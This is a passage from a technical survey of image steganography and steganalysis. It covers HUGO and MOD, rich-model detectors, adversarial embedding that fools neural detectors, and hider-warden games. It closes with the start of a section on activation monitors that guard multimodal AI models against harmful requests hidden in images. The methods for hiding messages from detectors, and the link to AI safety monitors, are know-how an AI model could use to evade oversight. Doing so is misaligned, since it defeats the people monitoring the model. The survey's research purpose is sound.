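The other case, a JPEG algorithm called MOD, went much worse for the hider. The weights in HUGO's distortion function followed a general rule, which was to protect common triples more than rare ones, while MOD's came from numerical optimisation against a particular set of features.

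In this kind of design, as Filler describes it, the steganographer writes a cost function with adjustable parameters. For a JPEG, the cost of changing a coefficient might depend on its neighbours in the same block and on the coefficients in the same position in nearby blocks. A program embeds trial messages in a set of images. The set can be small, and Filler used 80 images in one experiment with pixels. The program then measures how easily a support vector machine could separate the covers from the stego images, and adjusts the parameters to make this as hard as possible, which is the reverse of the detector's training objective.

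MOD was optimised in this way against 548 features. These are the 274 JPEG features of Fridrich and Pevný, computed once from the image and once from the reference image used for calibration. Keeping both sets, instead of subtracting one from the other, lets the classifier learn how to combine them.

Like HUGO's model, these features cover a limited range of values. The histograms cover only coefficient values from −5 to 5, and the counts of which values occur together in neighbouring blocks cover only −2 to 2. The Markov features stop at differences of −4 and 4. These limits make sense for a detector because most coefficients in a JPEG are small and larger values are too rare to measure well. But a hider who optimises against the features can make changes outside these ranges, where they will go unmeasured.

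Kodovský, Fridrich and Holub tested MOD at 0.10 bpac. A detector using the 548 features that MOD had been tuned against had an error rate, P_E, of 0.41, not far from guessing. A second detector, trained on 441 features that reached just beyond the range of the 548, had a P_E of 0.02. On 1,000 covers and 1,000 stego images, the first detector would make 820 mistakes and the second 40. The second used fewer features, so a larger feature set doesn't explain its success.

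To check whether the 441 features were simply better at detecting any kind of JPEG embedding, Kodovský, Fridrich and Holub used nsF5, an algorithm that nobody had tuned to the 548 features.

nsF5 ("non-shrinkage F5") refines F5. When a nonzero coefficient doesn't match the message bit, F5 moves it one step towards zero, so 3 becomes 2 and −3 becomes −2. The resulting histogram looks like that of the original JPEG saved at a slightly lower quality. But whenever a coefficient of 1 or −1 becomes 0, F5 has to embed the bit again in another coefficient, which wastes space. nsF5 avoids this with wet paper codes, as the Feature Correction Method does. It treats the nonzero coefficients alike, without penalties tuned to a detector.

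The 441 features can't explain MOD's collapse simply by being better in general, because the older algorithm did not collapse in the same way when the detector switched to them. The likely cause is that MOD was tuned against the 548 features. Embedding the message required some changes, and the optimisation favoured ones that barely affected those features. A detector that measured the neighbouring values could then pick up the changes easily. The same thing happened in the three-feature example.

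MOD's optimisation worked against detection with the 548 features, just as HUGO's had worked against SPAM. But it also made MOD easy to detect with features outside that set, so optimising too closely against one detector can leave a hider worse off.

HUGO suffered less than MOD, which fits the view of HUGO's designers that a large model protects against overtraining. But model size isn't the only difference between the two algorithms. HUGO works on pixels and has weights set by a general rule, while MOD works on JPEG coefficients and has costs fitted to a classifier. Two cases can't show which difference mattered most.

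### Repairing or widening the model

Once a steganalyst publishes an attack of this kind, the hider can extend the model to cover it. For HUGO, this only required raising one parameter, T, to 255. That increases the number of counts from 11.9 million to about 267 million, but each change still affects only 32 triples, so the work per pixel hardly grows.

Someone could try to repair MOD by adding the 441 features to the 548 and optimising again. This is harder because MOD's costs depend on a trained classifier, so as the feature set grows, the hider runs short of training data, just as the detector does. HUGO does not have this problem because its weights come from a formula that needs no training, but the formula is only a guess about which changes are risky.

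Widening the range of differences also leaves other statistics uncovered. Even with T at 255, HUGO's model counts only triples of differences along straight lines. A detector could instead measure how far each pixel departs from a prediction based on several of its neighbours, and nothing in HUGO directly keeps those errors looking normal. Kruse discusses a proposal to extend HUGO with such higher-order residuals. The embedding program would then account for the new statistics as well, and some changes that added little distortion under the old model would add much more.

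## Rich models and ensemble classifiers

From 2010 to early 2011, HUGO's designers, Bas, Filler and Pevný, ran a public contest to break it, called BOSS ("Break Our Steganographic System"). They released the HUGO program and BOSSbase, a collection of about 9,000 greyscale photographs, so contestants could make their own stego images to train on. Contestants then had to decide which images in a separate test set of 1,000 carried a HUGO message at 0.4 bpp.

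A team from Binghamton University won by classifying 80.3% of the test images correctly, although some were unlike those available for training. Guessing would have got about half right. Because HUGO makes most of its changes in textures and noisy areas, the team looked for features that still work there. *Breaking HUGO* (Fridrich, Kodovský and colleagues, 2011) recounts the work in chronological order, including the dead ends and false hopes, and the team's *Steganalysis of Content-Adaptive Steganography in Spatial Domain* is the technical paper on the attack.

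Steganalysts eventually used far more features than any earlier detector for pixel images had, along with a classifier that could handle them. They call the feature set a rich model and the classifier an ensemble.

### Predicting a pixel from its neighbours

SPAM's subtraction of neighbouring pixels amounts to predicting that they are equal. A rich model also uses better predictions. One of the simplest is the average of the pixels on either side. The residual is what remains after subtracting the prediction from the real value:

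r = x₂ − ½ (x₁ + x₃)

On a steep, even slope with the values 100, 120, 140 and 160, the differences between neighbours are all 20. SPAM keeps only differences from −3 to 3, so it excludes this part of the image. Raising the second pixel to 121 changes the differences to 21, 19 and 20, which adds less than 0.1 to HUGO's distortion function, compared with 1.41 in a perfectly smooth patch. But the residual between the pixel and the average of its two neighbours, 100 and 140, rises from 0 to 1. A detector that uses this residual can measure a change that SPAM would miss.

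Real textures are less regular than this slope, and no single prediction formula suits them all. In *Steganalysis in high dimensions*, Kodovský and Fridrich (2011) therefore used five formulas of increasing length. The longest predicts a pixel from three neighbours on each side. They applied each formula horizontally, vertically and along both diagonals.

They also combined the four directions by taking the minimum or maximum residual at each pixel. For residuals of 5, 0, 3 and −1, these are −1 and 5. The combinations are non-linear, and at an edge they respond differently from any single direction, because prediction across an edge tends to be poor while prediction along it can still be good.

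### From residuals to features

The detector next divides each residual by a chosen step size, rounds the result to a whole number and clips it to a small range, such as −2 to 2. With a step size of 1, residuals of 2 and 4 both become 2. With a step size of 2, they become 1 and 2, so the detector can tell them apart, but it loses some detail among smaller residuals. A rich model therefore includes several step sizes.

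The detector then counts how often each combination of neighbouring values occurs. The spatial rich model (SRM), the version that Fridrich and Kodovský published in 2012, counts combinations of four neighbours. Each neighbour has five possible values, so there are 5⁴ = 625 combinations.

Many of these combinations can share a count. A photograph looks as natural in a mirror, so (0, 1, −2, 0) and its reverse, (0, −2, 1, 0), should be about equally common. For linear filters, changing all the signs should also make little difference to how common a combination is. Merging such combinations reduces the 625 counts to 169 for a linear filter. Changing the signs turns a minimum into a maximum, so the detector merges the counts for the minimum and maximum filters and keeps 325. Each remaining count then covers more examples, which makes the statistics more reliable.

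The counts from one filter, or one such pair of filters, with one step form a submodel. *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* (2018) describes the SRM as using 45 pixel predictors, some linear and some that take the minimum or maximum of up to five linear residuals. With 12 linear submodels and 33 minimum or maximum submodels, a single step gives 12 × 169 + 33 × 325 = 12,753 features. The full SRM adds other steps and groups some of the linear submodels, which gives 34,671 features in 106 submodels.

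| Feature set | Year | Features | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAM | 2010 | 686 | Differences between adjacent pixels |
| CDF | 2010 | 1,234 | SPAM and 548 JPEG features |
| MINMAX+MARKOV | 2011 | 14,580 | 20 tables of residual triples, 9³ counts in each |
| CC-C300 | 2011 | 48,600 | 300 tables of JPEG coefficient pairs, 9² counts in each, all computed twice for calibration |
| SRM | 2012 | 34,671 | 106 submodels of residuals |

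The number of features for pixel images grew about 50-fold in two years. HUGO's own model, with 11.9 million counts, was still more than 300 times as large as the SRM, but all of them described differences between adjacent pixels, whereas the SRM used many kinds of prediction.

In *Rich Models for Steganalysis of Digital Images*, Fridrich and Kodovský (2012) also used training data to choose the model's parts. They trained ensemble classifiers on covers and stego images from a particular hiding method, then kept the submodels that improved detection most for their size. They tested this on HUGO, on another algorithm that hides messages near edges, and on an efficiently coded form of ±1 embedding. A steganalyst still has to supply the filters, but no longer has to guess which will work against a new algorithm.

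In all three cases, detection improved as the model grew and then levelled off, so a larger model is not always worth the extra computation. DDE Lab's *Feature Extractors for Steganalysis* (2011), the Binghamton group's collection of published programs, includes smaller sets that came after the largest ones, such as a set of 7,850 features as an alternative to the 48,600 JPEG features.

### Why a large feature set is hard to train on

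At the time, steganalysts often used a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel as their classifier. It can draw a curved boundary between covers and stego images, but it becomes slow when there are many images or features. The steganalyst also has to train it repeatedly to tune two settings.

With few images and many features, a classifier can also find accidental patterns that separate the training images perfectly but fail on new ones. A steganalyst could reduce the number of features before training, but this may discard information that the detector needs. For example, principal component analysis keeps the directions in which the data vary most, and these mainly reflect the content of the photographs because embedding has a tiny effect by comparison.

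Kodovský and Fridrich instead trained many simple classifiers, each on a small random part of the feature set. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose k of the d features at random, without repeats.
2. Using only those features, train a Fisher linear discriminant to separate the covers from the stego images.
3. Repeat the first two steps L times, with a new random choice each time.
4. For a new image, count how many of the L classifiers call it a stego image, and flag it if the count exceeds a threshold, normally half of L.

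They suggested values of about 300 to 3,000 for k and 30 to 150 for L. On JPEGs, accuracy soon stopped improving as they added classifiers, but it also depended on k, so they recommended trying several values of k.

### What each voter computes

A Fisher linear discriminant gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features, and compares the total with a threshold. It calculates the weights from the averages and spread of the two groups:

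w = (Σ_c + Σ_s)⁻¹ (μ_s − μ_c)

Here μ_c and μ_s are the average feature vectors of covers and stego images. Σ_c and Σ_s are their covariance matrices, which record how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together. Without the inverse matrix, *w* would point from one average to the other, like the direction Wei and colleagues compute for activations. The inverse gives less weight to directions in which ordinary images vary a lot.

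The Fisher discriminant can also use a feature that embedding does not shift. Suppose two features each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and embedding raises the first by 1 on average but leaves the second unchanged. With only the first feature, P_E is 0.31. The discriminant subtracts 0.9 times the second feature from the first, which removes most of the variation they share and lowers P_E to 0.13. The second feature helps because it indicates roughly what the first would have been in a cover.

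A discriminant needs enough training images to estimate these covariances. Kodovský and Fridrich tested HUGO on 9,074 BOSSbase photographs with 14,580 features. Training on half the photographs and their stego versions would provide 9,074 images, fewer than the number of features, so the covariance matrices would have no usable inverse. But each voter used only 1,600 features, which would leave more than five training images per feature.

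The smaller matrices also save time. Solving for the weights takes time roughly proportional to the cube of the number of features, so a single discriminant on all 14,580 would take about 760 times as long as one voter, or 15 times as long as all 51 voters together. The time needed to train a voter depends on k, not d, so a steganalyst can add features to the full set without slowing the training of each voter.

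On average, each feature appears in five to six of the 51 voters, and only about 40 of the 14,580 features appear in none. Any two voters share about 176 features. This limited overlap matters because voting works best when the voters make different mistakes. If 51 voters were each wrong 40% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong only about 7% of the time. Real voters learn from the same photographs and tend to fail on the same difficult ones, so voting reduces their errors less.

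### The result against HUGO

At 0.4 bpp, Kodovský and Fridrich's ensemble had a P_E of 0.205 against HUGO, compared with 0.300 for a Gaussian support vector machine on the 1,234 CDF features. On 1,000 covers and 1,000 stego images, the ensemble would make 410 mistakes and the support vector machine 600.

They changed the features and the classifier at the same time, so this comparison can't show how much each contributed. Their tests on JPEGs come closer to separating the two, because both classifiers used the same 548 features to detect nsF5, the algorithm that MOD's attackers had used for comparison. The ensemble trained in 70 seconds and the support vector machine in 250, with similar error rates. Tuning the support vector machine's settings took 8 hours in all.

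The difference in speed grew with the size of the feature set. With the 48,600 JPEG features, the ensemble took 30 minutes, while a single training run of the support vector machine took 7.5 hours. Fully tuning the support vector machine would have taken more than a month.

On the page where it distributes the program, DDE Lab describes the ensemble as about as accurate as a linear support vector machine, or slightly better, and sometimes slightly less accurate than a Gaussian one. It lists the ensemble's main advantages as "Speed. Period." Working independently of the Binghamton team, Chaumont and Kouider (2012) likewise considered the ensemble as accurate as support vector machines in *Steganalysis by Ensemble Classifiers*, but thought it needed less computation and was easy to run on many processors at once.

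If the ensemble is no more accurate than a Gaussian support vector machine on the same features, its error rate on the 1,234 CDF features would probably have been about 0.300 or slightly higher. Most or all of the improvement to 0.205 would then have come from the additional features.

Results with later feature sets fit this explanation. According to *Steganalysis via a Convolutional Neural Network using Large Convolution Filters* (2016), the SRM with an ensemble detects HUGO with an error of 0.13. A variant that projects groups of neighbouring residuals onto random directions, instead of counting combinations, lowers the error to 0.12 at 0.4 bpp. The main version of that variant in DDE Lab's collection has 12,870 features, just over a third as many as the SRM. If the 0.12 comes from that version, how the detector summarises the residuals mattered more than the number of features.

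HUGO's designers finished their distortion function before the SRM existed. The fall in error from 0.300 to 0.13 therefore measures how well the new features work against an algorithm designed without knowledge of them. A steganographer who knew about the SRM could choose different embedding costs.

### How weak features add up

Each of the thousands of features in a rich model may reveal very little. If a feature has a variance of 1 and embedding shifts its average by s = 0.1, a detector that uses this feature alone has a P_E of 0.48, barely better than guessing.

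Now suppose there are d such features and they are independent. If the detector adds them up, the shift in the sum is d × s, while the standard deviation of the sum grows only to √d. The two groups are therefore s√d standard deviations apart. With the threshold halfway between them, the error is

P_E = 1 − Φ(s√d / 2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. For 100 features, s√d / 2 is 0.5 and P_E is 0.31. For 1,000 features, it is about 1.58 and P_E is 0.06. So a thousand features that are nearly useless individually can form a good detector.

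This depends heavily on the features being independent. If every pair has a correlation of just 0.01, the error with 1,000 features is 0.32, slightly worse than with 100 independent ones. Variation shared between features is hard to notice in any one pair, but it adds up when the detector sums a thousand features. The variance of the sum is 1,000 × (1 + 999 × 0.01), about 11 times what it would be without the correlation. Adding more features of the same kind hardly helps, because the error cannot fall below 0.31 however many there are.

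But correlation hurts detection here only because embedding pushes all the features in the same direction as their shared variation. Suppose embedding raises half of the 1,000 features by 0.1 and lowers the other half by 0.1, while every pair still has a correlation of 0.01. The detector can add up the first half and subtract the second. The shared variation then cancels, the effects of embedding add up, and P_E returns to 0.06.

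This is why a rich model benefits from many kinds of filter. Two nearly identical filters tend to respond similarly to both a photograph's content and embedding, so the second adds little. A filter that responds to the same content but reacts differently to embedding can help remove the natural variation. We would expect the levelling off that Fridrich and Kodovský observed if later submodels mostly repeated earlier ones, although the example doesn't prove that repetition caused it.

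The formula also uses the exact shift that embedding causes in each feature, which a real detector has to estimate from training images. With 200 unrelated covers and 200 stego images, the typical error in each estimate would be 0.1, as large as the shift. A detector that weighted 1,000 independent features by these estimates would have a P_E of about 0.13 instead of 0.06. With more training images, P_E would move back towards 0.06. A classifier that can train quickly on large image collections therefore makes weak features more useful.

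### One linear classifier does as well

Each voter in the ensemble is linear, meaning it compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold. Adding the voters' 51 weighted sums would produce another weighted sum, which a single linear classifier could compute directly. The ensemble instead turns each sum into a yes or no before counting, so a voter that barely crosses its threshold has the same influence as one that exceeds it by a wide margin. Steganalysts had assumed that this step gave the ensemble a useful curved boundary.

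In *Is Ensemble Classifier Needed for Steganalysis in High-Dimensional Feature Spaces?* (2015), Cogranne, Sedighi, Fridrich and Pevný found that the ensemble was unnecessary. They trained one Fisher linear discriminant on the full feature set and used regularisation to keep it from fitting accidental patterns. This classifier performed as well as the ensemble on a wide range of hiding methods and rich feature sets, for both pixel images and JPEGs.

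A common form of regularisation adds a small constant λ to every variance in the covariance matrix:

w = (Σ_c + Σ_s + λI)⁻¹ (μ_s − μ_c)

I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the training images happen to have an estimated variance of only 0.0001 in some direction, an ordinary Fisher discriminant multiplies the gap between the two groups in that direction by 10,000, even if the gap is accidental. Setting λ to 0.1 reduces that factor to about 10. Adding λ also makes the matrix invertible when there are fewer images than features.

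The ensemble seems to achieve something similar by other means. Each voter uses few enough features that its estimates are fairly stable, and combining the voters averages out some of the remaining errors. This would explain why a single regularised classifier can replace it. The finding shows only that any curve in the ensemble's boundary gave no noticeable advantage, not that the boundary is exactly straight.

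Cogranne and colleagues also found that modern solvers could train the linear classifier with much less computation than the ensemble needed. These solvers can approximate the weights in small steps, without calculating and inverting the whole covariance matrix. So the ensemble's speed, its main advantage in 2011, did not depend on voting either.

The improvement against HUGO therefore came mainly from measuring more varied properties of the image. The linear classifier that later replaced the ensemble needed the same rich features. The ensemble made those features practical to use when the standard classifier was too slow. It also let researchers test new submodels in minutes or hours, whereas fully tuning a Gaussian support vector machine on the largest JPEG set would have taken more than a month per experiment.

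## Learned detectors and embedding that targets them

Rich models made HUGO much easier to detect, and steganographers changed how they set embedding costs. HUGO bases its costs on a particular list of statistics. Two later algorithms, WOW (2012) and S-UNIWARD (2013), instead base theirs on how predictable the image is around each pixel.

### Costs from directional filters

S-UNIWARD passes the cover through three filters, which respond to horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail. Where nearby pixels predict the image well in some direction, the filter for that direction gives an output near zero. The distortion function adds up the relative changes in these outputs:

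D(X, Y) = Σ |W_k(X) − W_k(Y)| / (|W_k(X)| + σ)

W_k(X) is the output of filter k at one position in the cover, W_k(Y) is the output at the same position in the stego image, and the sum runs over all positions and all three filters. The constant σ prevents division by zero. A change adds little distortion only where all three filter outputs are large.

Suppose raising a pixel by one moves the output of each of the three filters by 0.5, and σ is 1. In foliage, where all three outputs are 20, the distortion is 3 × 0.5/21, or about 0.07. In clear sky, where the outputs are zero, it is 1.5. On a clean edge, where one output is 40 and the other two are zero, it is about 1.01. S-UNIWARD therefore avoids clean edges almost as strongly as smooth areas. HUGO assigns low distortion to changes at a clean edge because the differences across it are large, even though a rich model can predict the pixels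 along the edge and detect changes there.

WOW uses similar filters but combines their outputs in a more complicated way. S-UNIWARD's formula also works for JPEGs, because the program can decompress the image and calculate how changing a coefficient would affect the filtered pixels.

*Universal distortion function for steganography in an arbitrary domain* (2014), the full account of S-UNIWARD, explains that its designers avoided using a detector's features to prevent the kind of overtraining that had made MOD detectable. In tests with the spatial rich model (SRM), WOW and S-UNIWARD were about equally secure, and both did clearly better than HUGO, even with HUGO's kink removed.

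The designers still needed detectors to choose σ. They first set it to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, just enough to avoid dividing by zero. The distortion assigned to changing a pixel then became enormous wherever a filter's output was close to zero, and the probability of a change rose and fell in narrow streaks across the image. Although the algorithm did not use a feature list, it still left this pattern, which the standard detector, the SRM, missed because it pools statistics from the whole image. A set of only 63 features exposed the streaks by comparing pixels that the algorithm would probably change with pixels that it would probably leave alone. Raising σ to 1 removed the weakness.

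### Looking where the message is likely to be

Wendy can exploit a hider's preference for some pixels even when the costs have no such flaw. She knows the embedding program, so she can run its cost function on the image she intercepts. Embedding changes each pixel by at most one, so these costs are close to those of the cover. She has to guess the payload, but a medium value works reasonably well. From the costs and the payload, she can estimate the probability that the program changed each pixel.

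Steganalysts call this map of probabilities the selection channel. An ordinary rich model adds 1 to a count each time a particular group of four neighbouring residuals occurs. maxSRM, a 2014 version that uses the selection channel, instead adds the largest of the four pixels' estimated change probabilities. A group in foliage might add 0.3, while one in clear sky might add 0.001. The detector therefore gives more weight to the places where a message is likely to be, and variation elsewhere in the photograph interferes less.

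Changes in textured areas are harder to detect individually, but if the hider puts nearly all of them there, Wendy knows where to look. *CNN-based Steganalysis and Parametric Adversarial Embedding* (Shi, Tondi and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier theoretical work which found that adaptive embedding can be less secure than random embedding if the detector recalculates the hider's preferences. Against such a detector, the hider has to balance how hard each change is to detect against how predictable its location is.

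### What neural networks measure

With rich models, researchers chose the filters and how to summarise their outputs, but a convolutional neural network learns much of this from examples. It slides small filters across the image, applies a simple non-linear function to the results, and passes them to another layer of filters. The last layers turn the outputs into scores for "cover" and "stego". Training repeatedly adjusts the filters and other weights to reduce the errors on covers and stego images.

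*Deep Learning in steganography and steganalysis from 2015 to 2018* (Chaumont, 2019) describes how steganalysts adapted these networks to very weak signals. Most steganalysis networks average the values in each small neighbourhood, which preserves more of the faint noise from embedding than keeping only the largest value, as networks that recognise objects often do. Many also start with fixed filters. Yedroudj-Net, from 2018, uses 30 from the SRM, which helps when a steganalyst has only about 4,000 pairs of covers and stego images. SRNet learns its first filters instead, but needs more than 15,000 pairs.

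In 2016, a network called XuNet became the first to outperform rich models, according to Luo and colleagues. The networks then grew quickly, from about 15,000 adjustable weights in XuNet to about 4.8 million in SRNet.

Networks can also use information about location that rich models discard. A co-occurrence table records how often a combination of residuals appears in the whole image, but not where it appears or what surrounds it. If a combination is normal in grass but suspicious in sky, the table adds both cases to the same count, whereas a network can combine the residuals with their surroundings before averaging. *Limits of Data Driven Steganography Detectors* (Kaziakhmedov, Dworetzky and Fridrich, 2023) points out that, in extreme cases, a network can decide from a single changed pixel.

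*Natias* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained both kinds of detector on S-UNIWARD images at 0.4 bpp, then tested them on images that a hider had adjusted to fool SRNet. The SRM had a P_E of 0.30, and CovNet, another network, had 0.17. CovNet was trained on 14,000 images and the SRM on 10,000, which may explain part of CovNet's lower error. But one would expect images made to fool a network to be harder for CovNet to detect than for the SRM.

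### Adjusting the costs to fool a known network

The procedure that trains a network can also calculate how its output would respond to a small change in each pixel. A steganographer with a copy of the network can use these numbers, called gradients, to choose changes that make the network classify a stego image as a cover. Unlike an attacker on an ordinary image classifier, who can change pixels freely, the steganographer also has to keep the message readable.

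ADV-EMB, an adversarial embedding method from 2019, does this by adjusting the embedding costs:

1. Calculate the usual costs, for instance with S-UNIWARD, and divide the pixels at random into a common group and an adjustable group.
2. Embed part of the message in the common group at the usual costs.
3. For each adjustable pixel, find out whether adding or subtracting one would move the network's output towards "cover". Halve the cost of the helpful change and double the cost of the other.
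4. Embed the rest of the message in the adjustable group. If the network still classifies the image as stego, start again with a larger adjustable group.

For example, suppose adding one and subtracting one each have a cost of 2. With the parameter λ from HUGO's embedding formula set to 1, each change has a probability of about 11%. If the gradient favours adding, the cost of adding falls to 1 and the cost of subtracting rises to 4, so the probabilities become 27% and 1%. The program is now much more likely to add than to subtract, but it also changes this pixel more often, 28% of the time instead of 21%. Adversarial stego images do tend to contain slightly more changes than ordinary ones.

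Fan and colleagues found that, with S-UNIWARD at 0.4 bpp, 94% of ADV-EMB images targeting SRNet fooled it. SRNet's error reached 0.52. It could exceed 0.5 because the detector's threshold was fixed.

They also tested USGS, a later method that makes several adjusted versions of a stego image. It discards those that the network detects and, from the rest, keeps the one whose filtered noise is closest to the cover's. Natias, their own addition, attacks the network's internal features instead of just its final score. It estimates how much each internal value contributes to the network's decision, then adjusts the embedding costs to weaken the values that indicate a message. The idea is that different detectors rely on similar features, so an image that disrupts those features should evade other detectors too.

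The table shows results for S-UNIWARD at 0.4 bpp with CovNet as the target. Every detector except the retrained one was trained on ordinary S-UNIWARD images.

| Detector | P_E, USGS | P_E, USGS with Natias |
|---|---|---|
| CovNet, the targeted network | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| LWENet, a different network | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| SRM, with hand-designed features | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| CovNet, retrained on the adversarial images | 0.18 | 0.19 |

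Out of 1,000 covers and 1,000 USGS images, the targeted network would misclassify about 1,025, the SRM 622, and the retrained network 365. Most of the hider's success therefore depended on the warden using a detector that had not been trained on such images. Natias raised the other detectors' errors by about two percentage points, but after retraining the difference was less than one point.

### When fooling a detector makes the image easier to detect

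These results don't show whether adversarial embedding still helps once the warden retrains, because they don't include a comparison with ordinary stego images. Ma, Guan and colleagues made this comparison for an earlier method in *Adaptive Spatial Steganography Based on Probability-Controlled Adversarial Examples* (2018). They chose which pixels to change using S-UNIWARD's costs, then used XuNet's gradients to decide whether to raise or lower each one. Their detector was maxSRM with an ensemble classifier.

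When the detector had trained only on ordinary stego images, its P_E on adversarial images was close to 0.5 at every payload from 0.05 to 0.4 bpp. After training on adversarial images, it detected them more easily than a detector trained on ordinary stego images detected ordinary ones. The hider would therefore have been better off without the adversarial step if the warden retrained.

Ma and colleagues' explanation is that the method pushed images too far by calculating changes that would make XuNet classify them as covers with complete certainty. This moved the images across the network's decision boundary, but also further from real covers. The researchers therefore calculated the gradients with a target score of 0.5, which represents complete uncertainty. They checked 100 images with the SPAM features, using a standard measure of distance between distributions. The original adversarial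 images were 30% further from covers than ordinary stego images were, while those made with the new target were 60% closer. The new images were also harder to detect than ordinary stego images after the detector had trained on them.

Embedding guided by XuNet's gradients evaded maxSRM almost completely in this experiment, while SRM kept some of its accuracy in Fan and colleagues' tests. This may be because Ma and colleagues followed the gradient at every changed pixel, whereas USGS adjusts the embedding costs only at selected pixels. Following the gradient at more pixels may work better against other detectors but also make the changes easier for a retrained detector to find.

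Researchers are still working out how to evaluate such attacks. *Performance Comparison of Adversarial Example Attacks Against CNN-Based Image Steganalysis Models* (2025) applied nine general-purpose attacks to XuNet, YeNet and SRNet. Before the attacks, the networks classified 98.2% to 99.5% of test images correctly. The study found that counting missed detections was misleading because several attacks visibly damaged the images. It proposes counting an attack as successful only if Bob can still read the message and the image passes a quality test.

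The quality test's lower limit is 30 decibels, or a typical error of about eight grey levels per pixel. In an example from Luo and colleagues, an ordinary S-UNIWARD image at 0.4 bpp scores 59 decibels, so its mean squared error is more than 800 times smaller than that of an image at the limit. An image could therefore pass the test and fool all three networks while containing far more distortion than steganographers normally allow. The study did not retrain the networks on the adversarial images, so it does not show whether retrained networks would detect them.

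### What an equilibrium would mean

A hider who expects the warden to retrain can change the method again, and the warden can then retrain again. Shi and colleagues treat this as a game in which the hider chooses β, the share of adjustable pixels in ADV-EMB. A larger β misleads the network more but leaves more traces. The original ADV-EMB uses the smallest β that works, so a warden can reproduce that choice and train on the resulting images. In the game, the warden has to guess which β to train on.

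This table gives invented values of P_E for a simple version with two choices each:

| Hider's choice | Detector trained on small β | Detector trained on large β |
|---|---|---|
| Small β | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Large β | 0.40 | 0.20 |

If the warden trains on small β, the hider does best by switching to large β, which raises the error to 0.40. The warden retrains and lowers it to 0.20. The hider then returns to small β, the error rises to 0.30, and the warden retrains again. This cycle can continue forever, so a researcher who stops it will report that steganography succeeds or fails depending on whether the hider or the warden moved last.

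At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. In this example, the hider would randomly choose small β for two-thirds of the images, and the warden would use the detector trained on small β one-third of the time. P_E would then be about 0.27. The hider can guarantee at least that much error, and the warden can keep it from going higher, so 0.27 is a fairer measure of security than the result of any single round.

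The warden wants to reduce both false alarms and misses, while the hider only wants more misses. But the hider's choice of β doesn't affect how often the detector flags covers, so for any given detector, the β that gives the most misses also gives the highest P_E. Shi and colleagues use this to replace the original game with one in which the warden's loss is exactly the hider's gain, which is much easier to solve.

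They calculated the equilibrium for S-UNIWARD and XuNet, then trained a better detector on images with the mixture of β values that the hider would use at equilibrium, rather than a single guessed value. According to *Deep Learning for Steganalysis of Diverse Data Types* (2023), the study compared error rates at equilibrium with those from simpler strategies, such as preparing for the worst case, and found that the game-theoretic approach had an advantage.

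This equilibrium holds only if the hider changes just β and the warden changes just the training images, because a new cost function or a different network creates a new game.

### Retraining in turns

The Min-Max method runs the contest for several rounds. The warden trains a network on ordinary stego images, and the hider makes adversarial images against it. The warden then trains another network on those images, and the hider attacks that one too. For each cover, the hider now has several candidate stego images and several networks to test them on, and keeps the candidate that does best against the network most likely to detect it.

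Suppose candidate A gets stego scores of 0.1 and 0.9 from two networks, while candidate B gets 0.4 and 0.5. A has the lower score from the first network, but the second would almost certainly detect it. Min-Max chooses B because its worst score, 0.5, is lower than A's. Keeping the older networks in the comparison makes it harder for the warden to detect the embedding by going back to one of them.

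Other researchers train a hiding network and a detector together, in a generative adversarial network. The hiding network sets the probability that each pixel will change, and the detector learns to detect the results. The first attempt, in 2017, was less secure than S-UNIWARD, but UT-GAN, from 2019, was more secure. Steg-GMAN, from 2023, trains against several detectors at once. In each round it updates the weakest detector and uses the strongest to improve the hiding network, which keeps the two sides more evenly matched.

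None of these procedures shows that the contest has reached a general equilibrium, which would require that the warden have no better detector available. Work by Kaziakhmedov and colleagues suggests that better detectors may exist. They removed noise from photographs and added artificial noise with known statistics so that they could calculate the best possible detector, then compared it with SRNet on 25 sets of images at 0.4 bpp.

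The best possible detector was almost perfect on every set. SRNet came close on smooth images but did much worse on textured ones. Kaziakhmedov and colleagues measured the gap by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random stego image higher than a random cover. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. On very textured images, SRNet's AUC was 0.3 to 0.4 lower than the best possible detector's. Adaptive algorithms put most of their changes in textured areas.

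Part of this gap may be impossible to close, because the best possible detector was given the exact noise-free version of each scene, which a real warden does not have. But SRNet recovered most of the loss when it was trained on many noisy versions of a single scene. The network could learn what it needed about one scene but had trouble doing so for thousands at once. An apparent equilibrium between today's networks could therefore end if the warden found a better way to model textured images.

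### How much a hider can still send

In 2010, HUGO could hide 0.3 bpp while keeping every tested detector's error above 40%. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, the targeted network's error was below 40% even at 0.2 bpp once it had been retrained. USGS did best with HILL, a 2014 cost function related to WOW, but CovNet's P_E was still only 0.35, compared with 0.32 for S-UNIWARD.

These experiments used images of 256 by 256 pixels. If the square-root law holds approximately, 0.2 bpp in such an image carries about the same risk as 0.1 bpp in the 512 by 512 images of the HUGO tests. By the 40% standard, the safe payload for a 512 by 512 image has therefore fallen from 0.3 bpp (9.8 kilobytes) to less than 0.1 bpp (3.3 kilobytes). Fan and colleagues had also shrunk their images from 512 by 512 pixels. Shrinking packs more texture into each part of the picture, which probably helps the hider, so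 the limit may be even lower in full-size photographs.

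## How activation monitors for multimodal models work

The steganalysis detectors described so far calculate their features from an image's pixels or JPEG coefficients. An activation monitor takes its features from the model it protects, which computes them anyway in order to answer.

A monitor needs little extra computation because it reuses these numbers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, gives an example using Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. A simple monitor that uses activations from all of Gemma's layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier built on a small language model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or about 21,000 times as many.

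A monitor also benefits from the model's interpretation of the input. If an attacker writes a harmful request inside a picture, a separate classifier has to recognize the text and interpret it. The model has to do both anyway to comply, so its activations may already separate this request from harmless ones. By the data processing inequality, activations can't contain more information about an attack than the input does, but they can make that information much easier to extract. But the monitor then depends on how well the model interprets the input. If the model doesn't recognize that a request is harmful, its activations may not separate that request from harmless ones.

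### One direction and a threshold

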